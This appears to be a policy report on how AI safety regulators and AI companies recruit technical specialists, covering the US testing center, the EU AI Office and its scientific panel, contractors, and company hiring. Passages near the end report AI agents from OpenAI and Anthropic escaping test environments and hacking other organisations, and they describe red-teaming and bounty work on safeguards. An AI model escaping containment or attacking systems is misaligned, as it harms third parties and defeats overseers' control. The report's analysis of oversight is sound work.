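A bill called the AI Security and Innovation Act would write the center's duties into law and raise its funding to $20 million. This would make it harder for an administration to abolish the center or change its purpose, so job candidates might expect their positions to last. The bill would not require anyone to act on a test result. It would raise funding to $20 million, but Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, thinks the center needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

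### Hiring from the companies, and losing people to them

The revolving door is the movement of staff between a regulator and the companies it oversees. People usually object to it because officials may go easy on a company they came from or hope to join. The reported objection to Burns was different, since the White House was in a dispute with Anthropic and distrusted someone who had worked there. Giving up stock removes a financial interest in a company, but it doesn't address an objection to the company itself.

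The case for hiring people like Burns is that a few companies hold most of the tacit knowledge about frontier models, and a director who has that knowledge can choose later recruits better. After April, anyone considering the job has to take into account that they might give up stock and be dismissed within a week.

Having a former Anthropic researcher run the center creates a risk of shared assumptions and favouritism, which the British institute also faces. The director also sees confidential results from Anthropic's competitors. OpenAI and Google might reasonably hesitate to hand over a model with its safeguards removed if they expected the director to return to Anthropic.

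Movement in the other direction, from government to AI companies, is at least as common a worry. Kelly, whose institute had negotiated Anthropic's testing agreement, later joined Anthropic as head of "beneficial deployments". Sharon Goldman describes this as one of several hires of former Biden officials that may have soured the company's relations with Trump's advisers. Nobody has shown that Kelly treated Anthropic leniently. But a regulator that checks for conflicts of interest only when it hires someone will miss any created by the prospect of a future job.

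Better evidence comes from the American patent office. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) compared examiners' decisions on applications from different firms. Examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them, and much of this leniency extended to other firms that might have hired them. Examiners may have favored their future employers because they hoped for a job, or because they understood those firms' inventions better and the firms valued that knowledge. The hope of a job looks much more likely, because the leniency was strongest in years when firms were recruiting and led to lower-quality patents, judged by how often later patents cited them.

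The finding applies only partly to AI. A patent examiner decides whether to grant a patent, but the center's staff can only report what they find, so leniency would take subtler forms, such as spending less time trying to break a model's safeguards. It would also be harder to detect, because economists could compare thousands of patent decisions, while the center had completed about 40 evaluations. And since only a few companies train frontier models, an evaluator might hope to work for any of them and be equally lenient towards them all, which would not show up as favouritism.

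A ban on hiring from companies would not end the suspicion either. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that Biden technology adviser Jason Matheny used a little-known law to hire staff with ties to a non-profit that had received money from a major investor in Anthropic. Some critics called this a conflict of interest, even though the staff had come through a non-profit rather than a company.

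The center could instead bar new recruits from testing their former employer's models for a year or two. This would be difficult because the center has only 30 people in six teams, an average of five per team. If two people on a team of five had recently come from OpenAI, only three could test OpenAI's next model. Publishing results would be an easier safeguard, since outsiders could repeat some of the tests and notice suspicious gaps, but the June order removed most of that safeguard.

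### Calling up specialists in a crisis

A government that cannot keep enough specialists might borrow them when something goes wrong. In November 2025 the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), a research organisation, published *Building AI Surge Capacity*, which examines how the United States could do this. It argues that keeping hundreds of specialists on competitive salaries would cost too much and would probably be impossible under federal pay ceilings. Specialists who stay at AI companies also keep their knowledge up to date.

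LawAI found three existing hiring routes that might serve, each with a serious limitation.

| Route | Advantage | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act | The government and the home employer can share the cost | Excludes for-profit companies, including the leading AI developers |
| Expert or consultant appointment | Open to people from companies | They may not do work that regular employees already do |
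| Schedule A appointment | Allows a wider range of work | No arrangement for sharing the cost |

Even these routes routinely take three to six months. A Secret clearance usually adds several months, and a Top Secret clearance with access to the most sensitive intelligence can take from six months to over a year. If hiring took three months and clearance another six, the specialist would start nine months after the crisis began. In February 2026, the British institute estimated that the length of hacking tasks models can manage doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, models would be managing tasks nearly four times as long by the time the specialist started as they did when the crisis began.

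The clearance rules also exclude non-citizens, who make up a significant share of America's AI experts, and past drug use can disqualify or discourage others. Conflict-of-interest rules may require people to sell company stock for a job that lasts a few weeks. LawAI adds that hiring managers often lack the technical knowledge to assess candidates quickly.

Its most ambitious proposal is a national AI reserve corps. The government would select and clear specialists in advance, train them together and call them up for short periods, with pay and job protection similar to those of military reservists. This would reduce delays, because the slow steps would be finished before a crisis. Joint exercises would also teach reservists a little about how an agency works, which newcomers otherwise learn only on the job.

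It would do less about conflicts of interest. When a company's own model causes a crisis, the government most needs that company's engineers but also has the most reason to doubt their impartiality. The company would want them at the same time, and LawAI expects employers to resist lending people when their skills are suddenly valuable. LawAI also suggests contracts that keep outside experts on call, which would avoid some of the hiring rules.

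A reserve also needs permanent staff to choose its members and judge their advice. It could strengthen the center but would be a poor replacement for it. It would not have changed much in June 2026 either, if Transformer is right that the officials who blocked Anthropic's models paid little attention to the technical evaluations they already had.

### Whether private bodies would hire better

Another possibility is to leave most of the testing to private organisations. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that the government authorise and oversee several private bodies, which would certify developers that opt in. In return, those developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by customers who misuse their models. Ball argues that an ordinary government regulator is unlikely to adapt fast enough.

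The hiring argument for such bodies is that they could pay more than the federal ceiling, make an offer in a week, and employ foreigners except on work that needs a security clearance. A private body also would not have to dismiss its director because the White House disliked the director's former employer. The argument seems right about speed and pay, and Burns might well have kept a job at a private body.

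The reply is that certifiers may not be independent. If developers can choose among them, a strict certifier may lose customers to a lenient one. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against this, but the pressure would remain as long as developers paid the fees. The cancer-drug studies that the philosopher Alvin Goldman cites suggest how much funding can matter. Those sponsored by drug companies reached unfavourable conclusions far less often. Evaluation firms already face a version of this problem. The Associated Press notes that AI companies can limit the firms' access to models and stop using their services.

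A regulator could weaken the pressure by assigning certifiers to developers itself, or by collecting the fees and paying the certifiers from a common fund. It could also repeat a sample of their tests and withdraw the licence of any certifier that missed too much. Private certification might reduce the number of experts the government needs, but it would still need some who could catch the certifiers' mistakes, much as the Emirates' nuclear regulator needed its own senior staff to check its contractors.

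Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan have drafted a bill along these lines. It would require frontier developers to have a licensed auditor, though not to follow the auditor's recommendations. The center would license and oversee the auditors, and its authorised budget would be $100 million, ten times its present appropriation.

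## The European AI Office: staffing a regulator with legal powers

The European Union has given its AI regulator the kind of legal power that critics want for Britain's institute. The European AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, and helps enforce the AI Act. Since 2 August 2026 it has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. It can demand documents, evaluate models and request access to them, and companies that do not comply risk fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, as Stan reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The Commission can also interview a company's staff and bar the company from the EU market, according to the Associated Press.

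The strictest rules cover models with systemic risk, meaning those that could cause large-scale harm, for example by helping someone make a chemical weapon or by escaping human control. Companies must now answer the office's questions about these models. To judge the answers, the office needs much the same expertise as the British and American bodies. It also needs lawyers who can build a legal case from technical findings.

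### What the staff figures count

When the Commission announced the office in May 2024, it planned for 140 staff and still had to recruit about 80 of them, according to Euronews (2024). It formed the office by reorganising an existing AI unit, so most of the first 60 or so people were probably already Commission staff. The office had 100 people by May 2025, as Kroet reported in *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI*. That autumn it had more than 125 and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Those recruits would have brought the total to about 160, but the office apparently fell short, since the Commission still put the figure at "more than 140" the following June.

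Four figures appeared in the summer of 2026, and they count different things.

| Figure | Date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Over 140 | June | Everyone in the office |
| Over 40 | June | The AI safety unit |
| 36 | 28 July | The unit that evaluates models |
| 38 | 31 July | Additional staff to monitor companies |

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, gave the June figures in reply to a member of the European Parliament, as Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The total of 140 includes lawyers, economists and administrative assistants, and some units promote AI instead of regulating it. Virkkunen added that most of the safety unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, which implies at least 21 technical staff.

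The figure of 36 comes from Stan. The European Commission does not list an evaluation unit among the office's six units, and evaluating models is mainly the safety unit's job, so Stan and Virkkunen were probably counting nearly the same people. Their figures may differ because they counted on different dates or treated support staff differently.

The 38 are additions to the office, and AP reported that they would "begin monitoring AI companies". If all 38 came on top of the 140, the office would have about 180 people. The Commission also advertised about 40 temporary posts for 2027, subject to a budget that the EU had yet to agree. Because the two numbers are so close, they may describe the same expansion, and adding them could count the same posts twice.

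Nobody has a reliable way to calculate how many staff the office needs. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, argued in December 2024 that its compliance and safety units alone should have at least 200 people. The safety unit has to cover five broad kinds of systemic risk, so a staff of 40 would mean an average of eight people for each. Britain's institute, which has no law to enforce, had about 250 employees in August 2025, about 90 of them technical, according to Transformer.

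### Who can take the job

The temporary posts for 2027 come with conditions that would put off many specialists. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) offers a first contract of one year, with extensions up to a total of six. Technology specialists, lawyers and operations staff would join at Function Group IV, the top category for the EU's contract staff, and paralegals at Function Group III. An engineer would have to move to Brussels, perhaps leaving a permanent job, without knowing whether the work would last beyond the first year. Staff who left at the six-year limit would take with them knowledge of how the Commission builds a case against a company, which takes time to learn and stays useful. Losing their technical knowledge would matter less, because much of it would be out of date by then.

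Transformer found salaries of $55,000 to $120,000 in the office's job postings in 2025. EU staff pay little tax, which narrows the pay gap with Britain's institute, but the office and the institute both pay far less than the leading AI companies. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, told Transformer that rigid pay scales leave the Commission little room to attract people from the private sector.

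Applicants for the 2027 posts must be citizens of an EU country, which rules out a British engineer at Google DeepMind or an American at OpenAI unless they also hold EU citizenship. Applicants must also know one official EU language thoroughly and a second well enough to do the job, and pass the EU's multiple-choice test for contract staff. The Commission sets minimum periods of experience for lawyers and paralegals but none for technology specialists. This lets it consider gifted young researchers, but its interviewers then have less work history to assess and must be able to judge technical skill themselves.

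The office is also under pressure to balance the EU's 27 nationalities among its staff. Baneth doubted that any rule requires this and thought it was more likely an unspoken political wish. Transformer reports that the pressure has slowed hiring and reduced the pool of candidates. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, thought the pool was already very small because many European AI experts move to the United States or prefer cities such as London and Paris to Brussels.

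Hiring takes months, and some candidates have accepted other jobs while waiting, according to Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk. For the 2027 posts, applicants had to register in a central EU database and send the office a separate form by 8 September 2026. When a post becomes available, the Commission searches the forms and may invite the best matches to a test or an interview. Since the posts are spread over 2027, a successful applicant could start about four to sixteen months after the deadline.

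The hiring rules have kept the office small, but it has still hired some strong researchers. Jan Brauner, from Oxford and RAND, was the safety unit's first member. Simon Möller joined from Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz from Britain's institute. At least two of the office's staff moved the other way, to the British institute, in 2025. In February 2026, staff from the office and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, published a paper on AI evaluations in the journal *Science*, according to the Joint Research Centre's *New paper in Science* (2026). The paper is about how much testing is enough to give useful information about risk without burdening developers excessively. The office must answer that question whenever it decides what to demand from a company.

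### Two senior posts that stayed empty

By June 2024 the office had filled all its senior posts except two, head of the AI safety unit and chief scientific adviser, according to Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission’s AI Office* (2024). These two posts most needed someone who understood frontier models. The Commission did not fill the safety post until December 2025, when it chose Matthieu Delescluse, as Bertuzzi reported in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* (2025).

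The Commission first looked among its own staff to fill the scientific adviser post, according to MLex's *European Commission turns inward searching for AI lead scientific adviser*. The Centre for Future Generations' *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* objected that Britain and the United States had prioritised experience in frontier AI companies. By its count, Britain's institute had taken less than three months to hire people with over 50 years of such experience between them. The EU had spent more than 100 days without filling either post.

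The Commission then advertised the adviser's job in November 2024 and received dozens of applications, but still had not chosen anyone by May 2025. It said it would prefer a European. It had reason to be cautious about hiring from outside the EU, because in 2023 it had appointed an American, Fiona Scott Morton, as its chief competition economist, who withdrew after a backlash that included criticism from the French president. EU rules allow the Commission to employ people from outside the EU when it needs them, so the obstacle was at least partly political.

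The job eventually went to Alessandro Abate, a professor at Oxford. The university announced his appointment in *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office* as the EU began enforcing key parts of the Act, so he was probably appointed around August 2026, more than two years after the office opened.

Neither appointee is known mainly for work inside a frontier AI company. Delescluse has two decades of experience in digital policy, which should help the unit get decisions through the Commission. Abate studies how to verify and control systems that behave partly at random, including AI. That work is good preparation for judging whether a test supports the conclusions drawn from it, but finding a language model's most dangerous abilities takes a different skill.

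The delay mattered because the office made several important choices in the meantime. Its rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, it hired contractors to help with evaluations, and the Commission appointed a panel of scientific advisers. The office had some expertise to draw on, since researchers such as Brauner could help judge the candidates, but a lead adviser who arrived in 2024 could have influenced all of these choices.

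### Sixty advisers

The AI Act also requires the Commission to set up a Scientific Panel. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). They serve two-year terms, which the Commission can renew. They advise the office and national authorities on matters such as how to evaluate models and which ones pose a systemic risk.

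The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) sets out the selection rules. Members need a doctorate or equivalent experience and a record of research on AI or its effects. At least four-fifths must be nationals of the EU or of Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway. Each of those 30 countries should have one to three members, though the Commission may waive the minimum if a country has no qualified candidate or if meeting it would leave the panel without important expertise.

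In *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, Zenner (2025) blamed member states for these quotas and doubted that countries as small as Malta or Cyprus could each supply someone ready for the work. Zenner, who works for Voss, wanted the Commission to look for people who had tested frontier models without working for the companies that made them, because earlier EU expert groups had too many generalists.

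The membership list published by the European Commission shows the effect of the quotas. Forty-nine members come from the favoured countries, all of which have at least one member except Liechtenstein. Seven countries have reached the limit of three. The other 11 members, one fewer than the maximum, come from elsewhere. They include Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian who is one of the world's best-known AI researchers, and Adam Gleave, a Briton who co-founded the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI. The panel therefore has some of the specialists Zenner wanted, though the quotas may have kept out others. The quotas are hard to justify scientifically, since an evaluator's nationality has no bearing on whether a model can help a hacker, but they may make the panel's advice easier for member states to accept.

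The rules on conflicts of interest are stricter than those on nationality. Members may not work for, or have a contract with, any provider of an AI system or general-purpose model. They must declare relevant jobs, consultancy and research funding from the past five years, and the Commission publishes the declarations. The ban on current ties excludes the people with the most recent inside knowledge of frontier models but admits those who have left. One member, Miles Brundage, worked at OpenAI until 2024. Members do not have to promise never to join a developer later, so the ban does not address the conflict of interest of officials and advisers who hope for a future job with one.

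The panel's main formal power is to issue a qualified alert, which warns the office that a model may pose a systemic risk in the EU. Bertuzzi reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* (2025) that the Commission planned to rely on these alerts for the year from August 2025, before it gained its full investigative powers. But it did not appoint the panel until ten months into that year.

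The panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 to discuss models that had escaped their developers' control, whether people can still monitor what models are doing, and AI that improves itself. It held its second regular meeting, the first in person, on 23 November, nearly six months after its members were appointed. They were still discussing what the panel's initial work on evaluations, cyber-attacks, manipulation, weapons and loss of control should cover, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

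The members also have other jobs. The Commission reimburses their travel, but it pays them for their work only when it appoints them to a task the office requested. This is a cheap way to consult people who would never take a one-year contract in Brussels. The office can also draw on more kinds of expertise than a safety unit of 40 could contain, but it does not gain 60 extra evaluators.

### From advice to a working test

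A panel member can advise the office to test whether a model helps people make a pathogen. Running the test requires access to the model, perhaps with its safeguards switched off, as well as computers and people who can build the test and have enough experience to interpret the result. The AI Act gives the office the right to evaluate the model, and the office pays contractors for much of the practical work.

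The contracts totalled €9.08 million, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) divided the work into six parts. Five deal with particular risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber-attacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and wider social harms. The sixth pays for software and cloud computing for testing AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision.

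For each risk, contractors hold workshops with the office to work out how harm might happen and how serious a result must be to cause concern. They then adapt public tests and develop new ones that only the Commission can use. Keeping a test private matters because a developer that has seen the questions can train a model to answer them. The office can also order red-teaming or an uplift study, which compares how well people do a dangerous task with and without a model's help.

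FAR.AI leads the weapons work for three years. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) names as its partners SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, which works on risk modelling. Three subcontractors add expertise on threats and on building tests. The consultancy Technopolis Group is working on social harms and previously helped the office prepare its code of practice for developers. Such contracts partly avoid the limits of the hiring rules, because a contractor can employ an American biologist when the office could not.

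The budget is modest, however. Split evenly over six parts and three years, it would give each part about €500,000 a year, roughly the pay of five people at the top of the office's advertised salary range. That might pay for a good set of tests, but probably not for a large uplift study of every important new model.

Using a small group of specialist contractors also creates some overlap. SecureBio (2026) had already won a contract for biological evaluations from the American testing center. That experience should improve its European work, but if both governments use similar tests and get the same result, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. A separate problem is that Gleave sits on the panel that advises the office on evaluation methods, while FAR.AI, which Gleave co-founded, sells the office evaluations. The independence rule concerns AI providers and does not prohibit this,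 but the office should keep Gleave from advising on FAR.AI's own work.

The office also has to judge the work it buys, as the Emirati nuclear regulator did. If a contractor reports that a model is safe because it failed a test for a dangerous capability, somebody in the safety unit must be able to ask whether it would have passed with a better attempt. Forty people can probably do this for a few investigations at a time. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) is more pessimistic about the Act as a whole, arguing that overseeing agents takes deep technical expertise and costly investment that governments currently struggle to provide.

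### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The office faced the first test of its capacity almost as soon as it gained its powers. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other organisations. Officials quoted in TVN24's *OpenAI i Anthropic muszą złożyć wyjaśnienia* said both companies had told the Commission before they told the public. The officials expected more details and left open whether they would take formal steps.

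The office sent both companies formal requests for information in October, after the panel's special meeting. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The panel contributed some of the questions. The office asked about every case in which a model had broken containment, whether any had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments and safety practices.

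This was a good use of borrowed expertise. Like Collins's laser-builders, regulators who send written questions learn little unless they know what to ask, and they cannot look around the company as an evaluator working inside it could. Someone who has tested AI agents is more likely to ask for the right logs, or to notice that a question about "incidents" would let a company leave out near misses. The regulator's legal powers make it harder for the company to refuse these requests.

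The office's permanent staff have a harder task in judging the replies. These arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. The panel had met in Brussels the day before, so it could not have discussed the complete replies. Its members can still help, but the office has to decide whether each company's explanation is complete and whether its changes would prevent another escape. An experienced engineer might find gaps by comparing the replies with the logs, but someone would probably have to test a new safeguard to find out whether it works.

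Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month, though it might wait until January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The office has shown that it can use its advisers to question companies, but in these inquiries it has not yet had to run a test or defend one against a company's experts.

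The companies may also dispute whether the Act applies. Some lawyers argue that it covers only models already on the market, and these agents were still being tested. A Commission official told Punto Informatico that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The official said this had happened when OpenAI's agents attacked the software platform Hugging Face. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that it could also argue that the escapes showed a failure to assess risk during internal research. To make either argument, the office would need to establish what the agents did, which systems they reached and what the developers could have foreseen, so its lawyers will depend heavily on its small technical staff.

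## AI companies that hire specialists from other fields

AI companies know frontier models better than any regulator does, but few of their engineers know how someone would make a chemical weapon or how a clinician recognises a delusion. So the companies hire domain specialists, many of whom have never worked on AI. American power companies faced a simpler version of this problem in 1979. They owned reactors but often ran them badly, so they sought help from people who had run reactors in the Navy.

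### What the nuclear Navy taught the power companies

In 1979 part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. That December the nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect its members' plants and raise their standards. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) draws on well over a hundred interviews to describe the appalling safety practices before the accident and how much INPO did to change them. The title refers to the risk that a serious accident at one company could ruin them all.

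INPO's first head, Vice Admiral Dennis Wilkinson, had commanded the first nuclear-powered submarine. By about 1990, 65 of INPO's roughly 400 staff had served in the Navy's nuclear programme, according to a letter by Pate (2015), who ran INPO at the time. Those 65 held nine of the top 11 executive posts.

The Navy's inspection practices carried over well to INPO. Wilkinson had helped set up regular evaluations of the reactors on Navy ships. His former assistant recalled in Nuclear News' *Ann Winters* (2018) that at INPO he set out to visit every nuclear plant in the country and attended the closing meeting of each inspection. A colleague said he went partly to make sure each company's chief executive understood the findings.

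INPO could not give orders as an admiral can, because it belonged to the companies it inspected. The Navy's culture also met resistance. *Resolving conflicting safety cultures* describes several plants as "wounded in the crossfire" between naval and utility ways of working. INPO also needed people who knew commercial plants. Only a third of a typical 20-person inspection team are permanent inspectors, and the rest are on loan from the industry, according to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies.

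The plants became much safer, but it is hard to separate the Navy's contribution from that of regulators and insurers, and Pate had served in the Navy himself. The recruits also understood reactors before they joined, whereas a virologist who joins an AI company has much more to learn.

### What a domain specialist does

According to OpenAI's job advert for a *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist*, the specialist helps write the questions and scenarios used to test whether a model could help someone misuse biology, and sets the criteria for success, which in effect define what counts as dangerous. A model may answer an alarming question correctly and still add nothing to what a student could find in a textbook, and an engineer without biological training could easily mistake such an answer for a dangerous one.

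The specialist also reviews the results, challenges weak reports and writes short risk judgements based on the findings, with recommended next steps. Some of these judgements go to the company's leaders. OpenAI asks for at least eight years of technical experience with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. It lists experience of AI safety evaluations only as "nice to have", so it evidently expects colleagues to supply most of the AI knowledge.

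*Why Are Two Of The Biggest AI Startups Hiring Chemical Weapons Experts?* (Konrad, 2026) describes two similar posts. *OpenAI is hiring a 'head of preparedness' with a $550,000 salary* (Rogelberg, 2025) describes a more senior one.

| Post | Pay | What the company wanted |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biosafety red teaming specialist | $158,400–$320,000 plus equity | Eight years' technical experience with weapons-related risks |
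| Anthropic, policy manager for chemical weapons and explosives | $245,000–$285,000 | A PhD in chemistry, chemical engineering or a similar field |
| OpenAI, research lead for chemical and biological risk | $460,000 or more, with equity | Someone to make technical decisions about biological risk |
| OpenAI, head of preparedness | $555,000 plus equity | Someone to lead work on risks from hacking to users' mental health |

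Governments may be able to compete for some of these specialists. Britain's AI Security Institute pays its specialists up to £145,000 (about $193,000), more than the bottom of OpenAI's range for the biosafety specialist. Equity could make the real gap in pay much wider, but it is still smaller than the gap for machine learning researchers.

The companies also need people who understand users. Konrad notes that AI labs already employ former government agents and counter-terrorism experts, who can presumably tell a recruiter for an extremist group from a student writing about one. For mental health, OpenAI set up a council of eight advisers in 2025 and later offered research grants. By then it faced several lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged users' delusions, some linked to suicides.

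That August, OpenAI admitted that its safeguards could weaken over a long conversation. Engineers who grade one answer at a time could easily miss this. A clinician, who is used to watching patients change over many appointments, might think to test for it sooner. But a council that only gives advice depends on the company's employees to build the test and act on the result.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, advertised for a head of preparedness in December 2025. The previous head, Aleksander Madry, had moved to work on AI reasoning in 2024. Altman's description of the job covered hacking, biology and systems that can improve themselves, and nobody is an expert in all three. The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety* reports that OpenAI chose Scandinaro, who had worked on AI safety at Anthropic. OpenAI therefore preferred an AI safety specialist from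 a competitor to a specialist in any one of the hazards. The choice makes sense if the main task is to decide which tests a model needs and whether the results can be trusted. Hiring him also gave OpenAI some of Anthropic's know-how, an example of knowledge moving through people as it did among Collins's laser-builders.

### How nuclear officials helped build a classifier

Some of the knowledge AI companies need is secret, so they cannot acquire it just by hiring a specialist. They can instead work with a government agency that has it, as Anthropic did with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons. In April 2024, NNSA staff began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in a top-secret environment to see whether it would reveal dangerous nuclear information, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share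 sensitive nuke info* (2024). There they could presumably ask questions that they could not have typed into an ordinary website.

After a year of this, Anthropic and the NNSA began building a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations into worrying and harmless ones much as a spam filter sorts email. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes how NNSA staff drew up a list of indicators that help to distinguish conversations about developing nuclear weapons from those about energy, medicine or policy. They wrote the list at a security classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to see it.

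This was possible because a warning sign can be less sensitive than the reason for it. A customs officer can learn to check a certain combination of goods more closely without being told what someone could make from them. Anthropic's staff could likewise build a filter from the warning signs without learning the weapons science behind them.

Testing the classifier was harder because the NNSA had to protect classified information and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so neither could give the other its best examples. Anthropic therefore took example prompts from the NNSA and generated more like them, some worrying and some harmless. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports more than 300 of these synthetic prompts. Anthropic ran them through the classifier, and NNSA staff checked whether its scores matched the right labels. Anthropic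 then refined the classifier and the two sides repeated the process.

The classifier caught 94.8% of the worrying prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall it labelled 96.2% correctly. These three figures also reveal roughly what the test contained. Since the classifier's only mistakes were worrying prompts that it missed, the share of worrying prompts, p, must satisfy

(1 − 0.948) × p = 1 − 0.962

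which gives p ≈ 0.73. In a set of 300, about 220 prompts would have been worrying and 80 harmless, and the classifier would have missed about 11.

Eighty harmless prompts are too few to show that false alarms will be rare. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless prompts would have about a 45% chance of making no mistakes on 80 of them. Real users also ask far more harmless questions than dangerous ones. Suppose they had 100,000 harmless conversations about nuclear subjects and 10 dangerous ones. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the classifier would flag about 1,000 harmless conversations and nine or ten dangerous ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 flags would be correct.

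Anthropic took the test as a sign that the classifier would not flag legitimate discussion. But when the company tried the classifier on some of Claude's real traffic, it flagged some harmless conversations about events in the Middle East. Anthropic corrected these errors with a second tool, which has more context because it summarises several flagged conversations together. The company acknowledged that real conversations often fall into grey areas that synthetic examples do not capture well.

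Conversations that the classifier misses are harder to count than false alarms, because someone would first have to find them. Anthropic reports that the classifier caught deliberately worrying prompts from some of the company's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running. This is encouraging, and better evidence than another round of synthetic prompts, but someone who really wanted a weapon would have more reason to disguise the request. Anthropic also does not say whether its final accuracy figures came from fresh prompts or from ones it had already used to improve the classifier. If it reused prompts, the figures are probably too high.

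The NNSA shared its indicators and corrections but not the underlying knowledge. Anthropic's staff may therefore be unable to tell on their own whether an unfamiliar question is dangerous, and will need to consult the officials again. This matters less for nuclear weapons than it would for hacking, because a good list of nuclear indicators should stay useful for years.

### Paying outsiders for results, and buying whole firms

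Companies can also pay specialists for individual findings. OpenAI runs "bio bounty" programmes, which offer awards to outside researchers who find weaknesses in its biological safeguards. A biosafety specialist maintains the challenge questions, reviews applications and invites known experts to join.

Paying for results partly solves the selection problem, because a red-teamer can show the company a safeguard failing. In biology, though, an engineer who sees that a model answered a forbidden question may not be able to tell whether the answer would work or how much it would help an attacker. OpenAI's specialist therefore leads a final review of each eligible submission's severity, likely impact and novelty before the company makes an award.

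A network of outsiders therefore needs at least one expert inside the company. The company also misses much of the outsiders' tacit knowledge. It learns that an approach defeated its safeguards, but may not learn how the researcher thought of it, which would help it anticipate the next attack. Because the company chooses the questions and the participants, a bounty can find flaws, but it is not an independent check on the company.

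A developer can instead buy a whole firm, as OpenAI did with Promptfoo, which makes software for testing AI applications. This brings in people who already work together, along with their tools, and should preserve more tacit knowledge than hiring one or two of them. But the developer can still lose that knowledge if the staff leave, and it gets only the expertise the firm had. People who are good at finding security flaws in an application may know little about pathogens or why a model deceives its users. The purchase also has a drawback for everyone else, because the testing firm is no longer independent of the developer that owns it.

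### Companies that start late

A company that builds up its safety work late can copy some of what others have learned. xAI, for example, did not agree to let the American testing center examine its models until May 2026, at least 15 months after OpenAI and Anthropic made similar agreements. A company that agrees this late has had less practice working with government specialists, though the delay does not show how good its own safety staff were.

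Anthropic planned to share its approach to the nuclear classifier through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could build similar ones with the NNSA. A developer that followed this approach could save much of the year that officials spent red-teaming Claude, but it would still need staff to adapt the classifier to its own users and recognise false alarms. A Chinese developer could hardly expect the NNSA's help and would have to find nuclear specialists in its own government. It might need help with other hazards too, since the safeguards on the Chinese model Kimi K3 did not stop it from attempting a simulated network attack.

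Another possibility is a shared body of specialists like the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) argues from the history of nuclear power and aviation that voluntary initiatives can use AI companies' expertise to address new risks. INPO has a great advantage over a government regulator because it can pay its staff as much as the industry does. Its members fund it according to how many reactors they own, and its 2010 budget was $99 million. Inspectors on loan from member companies also bring back what they learn at other companies' plants, so even a poorly run company can benefit from the best ones.

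This works less well with newcomers. Camacho (2026) reports in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO, but that only one of nine companies in a government programme for new reactors had joined its scheme for suppliers. Some of the others said they might join later. Their hesitation is partly reasonable, since INPO's methods were developed around large conventional reactors and many of these companies have not built anything yet. But they have not seen the benefits that persuaded the utilities, and a former regulator told Camacho that businesses question any cost that does not add directly to profits.

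AI companies have another reason to hesitate, because an inspector on loan from a competitor would see how they train their models. The oil spill commission expected the same problem in offshore drilling, where companies use more varied technology than nuclear utilities do and guard it more closely. AI companies are like oil companies in this respect. They could share specialists on hazards, such as biologists who grade dangerous answers, more easily than specialists on training.

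### Whether knowing the hazard is enough

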